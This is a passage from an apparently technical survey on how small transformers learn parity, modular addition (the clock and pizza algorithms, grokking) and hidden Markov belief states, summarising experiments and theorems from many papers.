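To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits. They used inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random initialisations for each function and length. For parity, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each additional bit and was near the theoretical limit of 1 at 30 bits. For majority, the increase per bit was 0.0018, about 28 times smaller but statistically significant, and for the first bit and the mean it was close to zero. Majority's sharpness also rose in separate tests on longer strings, where training on parity was not feasible. Majority's average sensitivity also grows with length, so a slight rise in sharpness at finite lengths fits the theory.

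These networks learned parity, whereas those of Altabaa and colleagues could not even fit their training examples. One likely reason is that Hahn and Rofin trained each network on many examples of a single length. Ten thousand steps with 1,024 random strings each make about 10 million strings, but only about a million different 20-bit strings exist, so a network trained at that length could see nearly every input several times. Hahn and Rofin also discarded runs that didn't converge, so their measurements describe the successful runs but not how often runs succeeded.

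The timing within a run also supports the theory. On 25-bit strings, the loss stayed high and then suddenly dropped to zero, and sharpness shot up at the same moment. With weight decay, the weights then shrank while the blow-up grew, as the trade-off predicts. Without weight decay, sharpness ended up lower, but even after 100,000 steps it was far above the level networks quickly reached on less sensitive functions.

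### A bias towards low sensitivity

If sensitive functions need finely tuned weights, random weights should rarely produce them. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues had already found this by experiment in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022). They drew random weights for transformers and for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and measured the probability that flipping a random input bit changes the output. For a function chosen uniformly from all Boolean functions, this probability is about 1/2. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the probabilities for transformers clustered near zero far more than those for LSTMs. With the smaller starting weights common in practice, both had low sensitivity, though transformers still had less.

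The difference persisted through training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, so there was no rule to learn. Sensitivity rose as the networks fitted more of the labels, but when both had reached zero training error, the transformers had learned much less sensitive functions. Sensitivity also rose when the networks were trained to classify sentiment in two collections of film reviews.

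Hahn and Rofin connected this preference to sharpness in a small experiment. They chose random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and then had each network label all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and networks trained on fewer examples learned less sensitive functions. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on the complete table of each true function and each learned function. The solutions for the learned functions were less sharp. This fits the idea that training fills gaps in the data with whichever function has the flatter minimum, although a correlation between low sensitivity and flatness does not prove that flatness is the cause.

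Average sensitivity doesn't capture everything, however. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at how sensitivity is distributed over strings. They prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has many strings on which no single flip changes the answer, once inputs are long enough. The number is at least

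n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

for a network with L layers and vectors of D components. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it at all lengths have zero volume. Majority has exponentially many, because most votes aren't close. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights for majority fill a region of positive volume, but they have not proved it.

Copying the first bit has no such strings either, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. The theorem therefore puts it in the same class as parity, yet transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem also applies only when n is large enough. With two layers and 128 components, as in Hahn and Rofin's main experiments, the formula requires about n^26.75 strings, more than exist at length n until n exceeds 200. The result also concerns random weights rather than weights found by gradient descent.

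In practice, layer norm adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits how much it can magnify small values. Kövér and colleagues prove that such a network cannot keep a fixed margin between its yes and no answers on arbitrarily long strings for any function that depends on its input, including majority. The network can still answer correctly, but with a margin that shrinks as the strings get longer. In the one-layer formula, the margin is 0.005 at 100 bits and 0.0005 at 1,000.

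### Low degree

The same preference has an algebraic form. If bits take the values +1 and −1, any function of them is a unique sum of products of bits:

f(x) = Σ_P λ_P · ∏(i in P) xᵢ

Here P runs over all subsets of positions, and the degree of f is the size of the largest subset with a nonzero coefficient. The majority of three bits, for example, is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 3. Parity over n bits is a single product of degree n. The coefficients determine the average sensitivity:

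as(f) = Σ_P λ_P² · |P|

For the majority of three bits, this gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Functions that put much of their weight on products of many bits are therefore sensitive, and by Hahn and Rofin's theorem they have steep minima on long inputs.

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks prefer the function of lowest degree that fits the training data. Suppose x₂ and x₃ are equal in every training string. The rules "x₁" and "x₁x₂x₃" then agree on all the data, and a low-degree bias favours "x₁". Abbe and colleagues proved a bias of this type for simpler models, but their evidence for transformers came from three example functions. Hahn and Rofin's result covers the full transformer architecture, but it shows a penalty only for degrees that grow in proportion to input length.

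Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive an upper limit on test error that rises with the degree and number of products. They construct a transformer for a given function, calculate its sharpness and the size of its weights, and assume that training finds a solution at least as flat, with weights at least as small. In their experiments, sharpness and weight size were both about 100 times lower in trained networks than in the construction. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with degree, as predicted. Degree 5 was the highest at which their networks converged, and training took many times longer there than at lower degrees.

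### Parity with a scratchpad

A scratchpad removes the need for a sensitive function. Instead of giving the answer at once, the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new result tᵢ depends on the previous result and one new bit:

tᵢ = xᵢ XOR tᵢ₋₁

XOR is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. For the string 10110, the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last digit shows that the number of ones is odd. Each step has sensitivity 2 at any string length, because its output depends on only two of the visible bits. The model still has to find those two bits, which is the selection task attention handles well. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity per step also stays constant for any procedure that keeps and updates a state with a fixed number of possible values. When they trained a small transformer to write out running parities, its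 sharpness remained low even at about 300 bits.

Low sensitivity removes one obstacle but does not guarantee that training succeeds. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that it does for a one-layer transformer that learns the parity of a subset of the bits. The model computes the answer in a tree. For eight relevant bits, it first computes the parity of each of four pairs, then combines these results into two, and finally into one. The loss has a term for every intermediate result, so a pair's parity provides a training signal before the model can compute the whole answer. In the proof, the gradient for each result concentrates on the weights that connect it to its two inputs. Each gradient step solves one level of the tree, starting from the lowest, so eight relevant bits take three steps and a thousand take about ten.

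The guarantee extends to models that train on their own intermediate results instead of the correct ones, if something keeps errors from building up along the chain. The number of examples it requires grows slightly faster than the square of the string's length. The tree also helps the model a great deal, because whoever designs the training has already broken the problem into pairs.

Lintilhac and Shaikh reach a similar conclusion for parity over all the bits. For an idealised learner that finds flat solutions with small weights, their upper bound on the error grows linearly with length when the model writes out running parities and exponentially when it answers in one pass. The guarantee for one-pass parity therefore weakens quickly as length grows, but this does not prove that training must fail.

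## Modular addition

Parity is addition modulo 2, because it is the remainder after dividing the number of ones by 2. Modular addition extends this to other moduli, usually with just two inputs. Given a and b between 0 and p − 1, the network has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 12, 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a clock face. The difficulties of long inputs don't arise here, but knowing only one of the numbers leaves all p answers equally likely, so the network has to combine both tokens, and do so nonlinearly.

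With p = 59, there are only 3,481 possible inputs. Each number is an arbitrary token with a learned vector, so the network starts with no information that 8 comes after 7. Researchers have analyzed many one-layer networks trained on this task and disagree about whether the networks use two algorithms or one. The dispute is about what learned attention contributes.

### Numbers on a circle

Trained networks often arrange the numbers' vectors in circles:

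E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, and with k = 17 they are 17 places apart. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and full turns don't change the resulting position, just as multiples of p don't change a sum modulo p.

Most networks use several frequencies at once, because one circle separates the answers poorly. If a network with p = 59 scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong ones score 0.994. If it adds the scores from frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and no other scores more than 1.94. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

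### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compare two ways of adding the angles. The clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, multiplies the inputs' coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = cos wa · sin wb + sin wa · cos wb

The dot product of this point with (cos wc, sin wc) gives the logit of c, its score before the final softmax:

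clock logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Attention can supply the multiplication, because a head multiplies value vectors by weights that themselves depend on the inputs.

The pizza needs no such product. It averages the two vectors:

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average points along half the angle of the sum, or in exactly the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The MLP then doubles the angle. This also removes the ambiguity, since half a turn doubled is a full turn. Each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc inside the circle, which gives the algorithm its name. Its logits have an extra factor:

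pizza logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For 10 + 3 with p = 12 and k = 1, the inputs are at 300° and 90°. The clock adds these to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza's average points to 15°, which doubles to 30°, but the average has a length of only 0.26.

For some pairs the average is zero. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the origin, so the MLP can't distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with p = 59 the extra factor still falls to 0.027 for the worst pairs. The worst pairs differ between frequencies, so when a pair's average is close to zero on one circle, the network can use another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network of this kind, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with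 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

### Constant and learned attention

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on 80 per cent of the pairs, with p = 59. One kind had constant, uniform attention, so its heads just added the inputs. The other learned its attention weights as usual. The two kinds differed on two measures.

Gradient symmetry compares how a logit changes with small changes in a's vector and in b's. In the pizza the two responses are the same, because the logit depends only on the sum of the vectors. In the clock they generally differ, because each input's effect depends on the other's coordinates. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference alone determines the logit, as in the pizza.

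| Measure | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also isolated each of three circles in the constant-attention network and compared the logits it produced with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99.2 per cent of the variance, compared with about 75.5 per cent for the clock formula.

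To see what decides between the algorithms, they blended the two kinds of attention:

weights = α · learned + (1 − α) · constant

Networks with a low α mostly learned pizzas and those with a high α mostly learned clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. As network width grew from 32 to 512, the boundary moved to higher values of α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening the network lets the MLP do more, while each attention weight remains a single number. Architecture doesn't completely determine which algorithm a network learns. A network of width 1,024 with fully learned attention produced a pizza after several tries, and in one run with learned attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

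This comparison covers only networks with circular embeddings, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

### How the MLP doubles an angle

An MLP can double an angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. (ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero.) Trained networks spread the work over many more neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that a neuron that reads the average with phase φ writes to the answers with phase 2φ. Leaving aside the pizza's extra factor, the sum over neurons approximates an integral over a full turn:

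∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, and the approximation is good if the phases are spread evenly. In the network they studied most closely, the error was 3 to 5 per cent for each of its four frequencies. They then trained 150 more networks with other random seeds. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and the errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies in those networks.

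He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phases in a network without attention, which adds the two input vectors and passes the sum to an MLP. After training it with p = 23, they replaced ReLU with other functions. With |x| or x² it still answered every question correctly, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance. The averages v and −v stand for the same sum, so the neurons' combined response should be the same for both, but with x or x³ the response to −v is the negative of the response to v.

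Squaring makes it possible to calculate what the pizza's weak spot costs. The extra factor is then squared as well, and each frequency contributes

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

The network therefore also raises the logits of the wrong answers 2a and 2b. If all frequencies are present, these false peaks are half as high as the true one, and the softmax makes their probabilities negligible once the logits are large enough.

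ReLU networks can correct the weak spot more directly. Yip and colleagues were puzzled to find that the logits of their constant-attention network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. The absolute-value part of ReLU did produce pizza logits (R² 0.99). The discrepancy came from a weaker second frequency in most neurons, twice the main one, which adds a term proportional to

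−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

This term helps the right answer most when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, which is where the pizza algorithm fails. If its coefficient is half that of the pizza term, the factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) stays between 0.50 and 0.75 for every pair. Zhong and colleagues had seen the same correction as extra circles, though these contributed little by the end of training. A network can thus add its inputs using the pizza algorithm and still produce logits like those of the clock algorithm, so the logits alone don't show which algorithm it uses.

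### One disc or two algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that constant and learned attention lead to the same algorithm. They look at what the neurons in the MLP receive before ReLU. For most neurons this is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ = ψ in every neuron of a given frequency, the input to that group of neurons depends on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. Over all inputs, these fill the pizza's disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the group's input depends on all four coordinates of the two inputs, which form a torus (the surface of a doughnut), with one circle for each input. In a clock whose attention had already added the angles, the MLP would receive a single circle.

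They examined two networks released by Zhong and colleagues, one thought to use the pizza algorithm and the other the clock algorithm. In the frequency group shown for each, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and both networks formed the disc. An MLP that received the sum of the input vectors also formed the disc. An MLP that received the two vectors side by side formed a torus, with about 25 per cent of the variance in each of four components.

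They then trained 703 networks of each of the four types and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. In the first three types, these pairs clustered around a = b, as expected if φ and ψ are nearly equal. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two attention variants were at least five times closer to each other than either was to the side-by-side MLP.

Adding the inputs may therefore matter more than whether the attention weights are learned. An MLP that gets the vectors side by side has separate weights for each, while a head applies the same value matrix to both and sums the results. Zhong and colleagues gave a and b separate embedding tables and added the vectors afterwards. This network could have placed the two inputs in different directions and so recovered the side-by-side arrangement, but it behaved much like the ordinary adding network. This suggests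 that the effect of adding is a bias and not a hard limit.

The evidence for a single algorithm has gaps. Principal components measure how much a signal varies, not how much the answer depends on it, so the remaining 1 per cent could still matter. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found some neurons in learned-attention networks that respond directly to a + b, so attention does a little multiplication. Gradient symmetry still separated their two attention variants fairly well, though not in every case. What Zhong and colleagues measured therefore seems to be a real difference of degree, with learned attention adding a weak product to a mostly pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' stronger claim, that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice", goes beyond the sizes and training settings they tested. Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

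### The Chinese remainder theorem

Mostly the same researchers had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both algorithms. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders for moduli with no common factor together determine a number smaller than their product. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 and finding the one answer that fits both.

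A prime modulus can't be split in this way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks use an approximate version of this split. Numbers that leave the same remainder form a set called a coset. A neuron whose frequency divides the modulus responds equally to all members of a coset. Other neurons respond to an approximate coset, a set of numbers close together on the neuron's circle. Each frequency narrows the answer to such a set, and only the right answer is in all of these sets.

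They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If m frequencies are drawn at random and each contributes a clock logit, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of n = 59, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough, and most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained had three to five. For a modulus a thousand times larger, nine are enough. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with the modulus, with nearly the same constants whether attention is constant or learned.

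The link to the theorem is looser. With n = 66, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 11, McCracken and colleagues found that all their architectures were biased toward frequencies that produce exact cosets. But networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't produce exact cosets. The account also can't settle the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms, because by design it leaves out how a network computes each frequency's contribution. And it doesn't explain why a one-layer MLP with fixed input vectors learns all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, while the same network with learned embeddings uses only a few.

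### Grokking

Modular addition is the standard task for studying grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later. Singh and colleagues shortened or lengthened this delay by moving the normalisation step. In their attention-free network, He and colleagues followed grokking while training on 75 per cent of the pairs with strong weight decay. The network first memorised its examples. It also got the mirror image (b, a) of each memorised pair right, because it adds the inputs and so their order makes no difference, but it failed on all other new pairs. Each neuron already contained a mixture of frequencies. Weight decay then removed all but the strongest frequency from each neuron, and the test loss fell sharply. In a last, slower stage, weight decay pushed test accuracy towards 100 per cent.

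Which frequency becomes strongest in a neuron depends largely on luck. In the simplified training that He and colleagues analyse, each frequency in a neuron grows independently, and it grows faster the larger it already is and the closer its output phase is to twice its input phase. A small initial lead therefore turns into dominance. This explains which frequency dominates, but not why training finds waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition, and it derives the preference for them from the statistics of the training data.

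Learned attention seems to slow this process down. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) fixed the attention weights at 1/3 for each of the three tokens a, b and "=". With this change, a standard network reached 100 per cent test accuracy in all ten runs, without the long delay. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, also found that uniform attention sped up their baseline, a one-layer transformer without normalisation that learned from 30 per cent of the pairs with p = 113. The baseline itself generalised within 50,000 epochs in only 8 of 25 runs. The pizza algorithm needs only equal weights on a and b, so learning the weights adds freedom that the solution doesn't use.

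Attention is only one influence on the delay. Hampton and colleagues also tested a package of changes that included rescaling every residual-stream vector to length 1. All 25 runs with the package generalised, after an average of 768 epochs. When they tested the components separately, rescaling alone was not enough, and some networks without it also generalised, though more slowly. The package succeeded in all ten runs of addition modulo 97 but in none modulo 59, where they had kept the initial frequencies they used for the larger primes.

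### Other group operations

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements that is associative and can always be undone. Multiplication modulo a prime, with zero left out, is another, and it becomes addition when each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that transformers learn multiplication as addition of these logarithms. When the numbers are sorted by logarithm, the learned weights show the same kind of structure as in addition. Earlier work had reported that the weights use all frequencies with no clear pattern, but only because it kept the numbers in their usual order.

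*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) notes that every finite group in which order doesn't matter is a combination of modular additions, so the same analysis covers all of them. Bitwise XOR is the case where every modulus is 2. When order matters, as with permutations, the evidence is contested. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks represent group elements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found circuits built on cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear for every group, but they tested only modular addition.

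A pretrained language model may not need a special circuit for cycles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days and months. The model first computes the ordinary sum with a general base-10 mechanism (a later section covers multi-digit addition), then maps it to a cycle of 24, 7 or 12. The first step still uses waves of several periods, which the study traced to just 28 neurons.

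## Predicting a hidden Markov process

In modular addition, the two inputs determine the answer, but a model that predicts text can rarely be certain of the next word and can at best assign probabilities. Predicting the output of a hidden Markov model is a small version of this problem in which one can calculate the best possible probabilities. A hidden Markov model is a random process with a few internal states. At each step it moves to a new state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a token. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

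Much of the work on how transformers predict hidden Markov processes uses a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, both numbered 0, 1 and 2. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays in the same state. It then emits a token, which has the same number as the new state with probability α and is each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the process stays in the same state 70 per cent of the time, and the token matches the state 60 per cent of the time.

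### Exact updating

To predict the next token, an observer needs a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given all the tokens so far. The observer updates it with Bayes' rule after each token. Suppose the initial belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the first token is 0. State 0 is three times as likely to emit this token as either other state, so the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The process may then change state, which shifts the belief to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the next token is 1, the observer multiplies these numbers by the token's probability in each state (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) and gets (0.096, 0.156, 0.052). Dividing by their total, 0.304, gives the new belief (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

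For a whole sequence, let T(z) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token z. With p₀ as the initial belief,

exact belief = p₀ · T(z₁) · T(z₂) ⋯ T(z_d) / (sum of the components of the numerator)

Each token's effect depends on the belief when the token arrives. An attention head adds up value vectors that each depend on a single source token, so a single attention layer can't carry out this chain of multiplications.

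If the hidden state never changes, taking logarithms gets around the problem by turning products into sums. Each 1 then adds ln 3 to the log-odds of state 1 against either of the others, and a head can collect these contributions. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies the inference of hidden causes, where an ideal learner needs to track only the log-odds. In Mess3, however, the hidden state can change between tokens. Accounting for the possible changes means adding probabilities, and taking logarithms doesn't simplify a sum.

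### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Transformers trained on Mess3 nevertheless come close to the exact beliefs. Each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible token sequences make up the process's belief-state geometry, which for Mess3 is a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear map from the 64-component vectors in a transformer's final layer to the exact beliefs. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal.

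A linear map from 64 dimensions might be flexible enough to produce such a shape from unrelated vectors, so the experiment included several controls. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the fitted points collapse to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training. This last control matters because *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) found that an untrained transformer could show nearly the same transitions between states as a trained one when the tokens made the states easy to identify. The trained network did clearly better only when the tokens were less informative.

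### Updating by addition

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how attention approximates these beliefs. They trained one-layer transformers on Mess3, one for each pair of α and x values, and examined the residual stream after attention and after the MLP. Only the vectors after the MLP matched the exact geometry. Those after attention formed a different fractal.

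To explain it, they ask what the best belief would be if each past token could only make its own independent correction to the starting point:

constrained belief at d = p₀ + Σₛ [P(state at d | token at s) − p₀]

Here p₀ is the stationary distribution, the belief of an observer who has seen no tokens. Each bracket is the change that the token at s would make to this belief if it were the only token known. With α = 0.6, a 1 as the most recent token contributes (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133).

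For an older token, the correction has to allow for moves since then. In Mess3, each step multiplies any deviation from p₀ by 1 − 3x, which is 0.55 when x = 0.15. After the tokens 0, 1, 1, the constrained belief in state 1 is therefore

0.333 − 0.55² × 0.133 + 0.55 × 0.267 + 0.267 = 0.706

The second term comes from the 0, two steps back, and the others from the two 1s. The exact belief in state 1 is 0.695.

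| Tokens seen | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| 0, 1 | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) |
| 0, 1, 1 | (0.174, 0.695, 0.131) | (0.207, 0.706, 0.086) |
| a long run of 1s | (0.091, 0.818, 0.091) | (0.037, 0.926, 0.037) |

After three tokens, the two beliefs give next-token probabilities that differ by at most one percentage point. They differ more when the same token repeats. Late in a long run of 1s, exact updating raises the probability of state 1 by only 0.22 at each new token, from 0.60 back to 0.82, because the observer already expected state 1. The constrained update adds 0.27 every time, so its probability for state 1 ends up too high.

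### The predicted attention pattern

This formula has the same form as the output of an attention head. The direction of each correction depends only on the source token, so the value vector can supply it. The size depends only on the distance, so the attention weight can supply that:

A(d + 1, s) = (1 − 3x) · A(d, s) for every s before d

With x = 0.15, a token's weight should fall to 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09 of its original size as the destination moves one to four steps further away. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a score that falls by about 0.60 per step is enough to produce this pattern.

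The trained networks matched the prediction closely. Their attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present and fell with distance at the predicted rate. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of the triangle. Attention weights have to sum to one, and the networks adjusted the lengths of the value vectors to compensate. For example, the second position has only one earlier token to attend to and gave it an unusually large weight. The value vector of that first token was shorter, so its product with the weight still matched the prediction.

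The theory also predicts that each token's embedding, the vector that enters the layer, is parallel to its value vector. The two were parallel at every position, but at the first two positions the embeddings pointed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Piotrowski and colleagues have no explanation for this.

The geometry after attention matched the constrained formula well for α between about 0.2 and 0.6, and the deviations grew gradually outside this range. One possible reason is that the sum of corrections can fall below 0 or exceed 1. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.8, for example, a long run of 1s would give state 1 a "probability" of 1.37. At this x, the constrained belief is a valid distribution for every sequence only if α is between 0.18 and 0.63, which is close to the range where the formula matched well. These limits change with x, however, and Piotrowski and colleagues left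 a full account of the deviations to future work.

### When the influence changes sign

If x is greater than 1/3, the process is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay, and the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At the extreme, x = 0.5, the process never stays in the same state and the factor is −0.5. Observing a 1 is then evidence for state 1 now, against it one step later, and weakly for it again two steps later, so its correction has to be multiplied by 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on at successive steps.

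One head cannot produce the alternating sign. Its attention weights are never negative, and a source token's value vector is the same for every destination, while the sign depends on the distance between source and destination. Two heads can produce it if their value vectors point in opposite directions. In the simplest solution, one head attends to tokens an even number of steps back and the other to tokens an odd number back. Within each head, the weight is multiplied by (1 − 3x)² for every two steps back, which is 0.25 when x = 0.5.

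Piotrowski and colleagues' results fit this argument. With x = 0.5, networks with one head learned a distorted version of the belief geometry and made worse predictions. Networks with two heads learned a geometry that closely matched the exact one, and the heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions. Subtracting one head's contribution from the other's produced the predicted alternation. One layer with two heads was enough for good predictions at every setting of α and x they tested.

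The factor 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of Mess3's transition matrix, and the only one other than 1, which every transition matrix has. A process with several different eigenvalues needs a separate decay rate for each, but a single head has only one set of weights. The theory therefore links the number of heads to a measurable property of the data, although it doesn't predict what each head does in a larger network. The detailed correspondence fails when the first layer has many heads, presumably because the heads can divide the computation in many ways that produce the same sum.

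### What the MLP repairs

The MLP transforms the geometry produced by attention into the exact one, stretching some regions and compressing others. For a long run of 1s, it has to lower a belief from 0.93 to 0.82. It receives only the combined result of attention, so it can correct a belief only if attention has already mapped sequences with different correct beliefs to different points. Piotrowski and colleagues report that distinct regions stayed well separated, but they did not work out the function that the MLP computes or explain why gradient descent splits the computation between attention and the MLP in this way.

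The two-dimensional theory also leaves out part of the signal. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, two principal components explained 89 per cent of the variance after attention, and three explained 99 per cent. At x = 0.5 and the same α, two components explained 80 per cent and three explained 89 per cent. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that the alternating signs may account for the extra dimensions.

Even with more layers and much longer training, transformers may not fully match exact Bayes. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each. The error in the beliefs read from the final layer fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, along with the prediction loss. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the belief error later rose again and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that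 training converges on a representation close to the exact beliefs but not equal to them, and that the network can pass closer to the exact beliefs before it settles there. A simple model of this reproduces the shape of the error curve but not its values.

The remaining error can be very small. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on hidden Markov models. At lengths up to the 20 tokens used in training, the uncertainty (entropy) of its predictions differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average. A second transformer with 2.7 million parameters, used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits. That is about 650 times larger, so parameter count alone evidently doesn't determine accuracy.

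### Other processes and deeper models

Constrained updating fails completely on some processes. Shai and colleagues also studied one called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. No earlier token by itself gives any information about the current state, so every correction in the constrained formula is zero except the latest token's. An observer has to consider several tokens together, for example to notice that a bit is not the XOR of the previous two and so must be random. A network therefore needs to combine tokens before it can gather useful evidence, and one layer of independent corrections doesn't do this.

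Shai and colleagues found that a transformer could learn RRXOR's 36 belief states, but they could recover the full geometry only by joining the residual-stream vectors from all layers, not from the final layer alone. They explain that different belief states in RRXOR can lead to the same next-token prediction, so the network can drop the distinction before the output. The network still represented more than the next token. Distances between its belief representations correlated strongly with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much less with differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

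More layers help because matrix products can be grouped in any way. A network can combine neighbouring tokens first, then pairs of pairs, and so on, covering twice as many tokens with each layer. (The section on state tracking returns to this idea for processes without randomness.) *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) proves that a transformer with L layers can fit any hidden Markov model on sequences of at least 2^L tokens. In the conference version of their paper, Piotrowski and colleagues report that, for Mess3, later layers refine the first layer's constrained beliefs.

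The depth a network needs in practice depends on how quickly the influence of past tokens fades. Hu and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on 5 million sequences of 120 tokens for each process. When the transition and emission probabilities were random, only recent tokens mattered much, and a fixed number of layers was enough at any length they tested. For processes with long memories, the required depth grew roughly with the logarithm of the sequence length. In the hardest case, the process had a long memory and rarely emitted a token that revealed its state. Transformers of every depth did poorly on it, even on short sequences.

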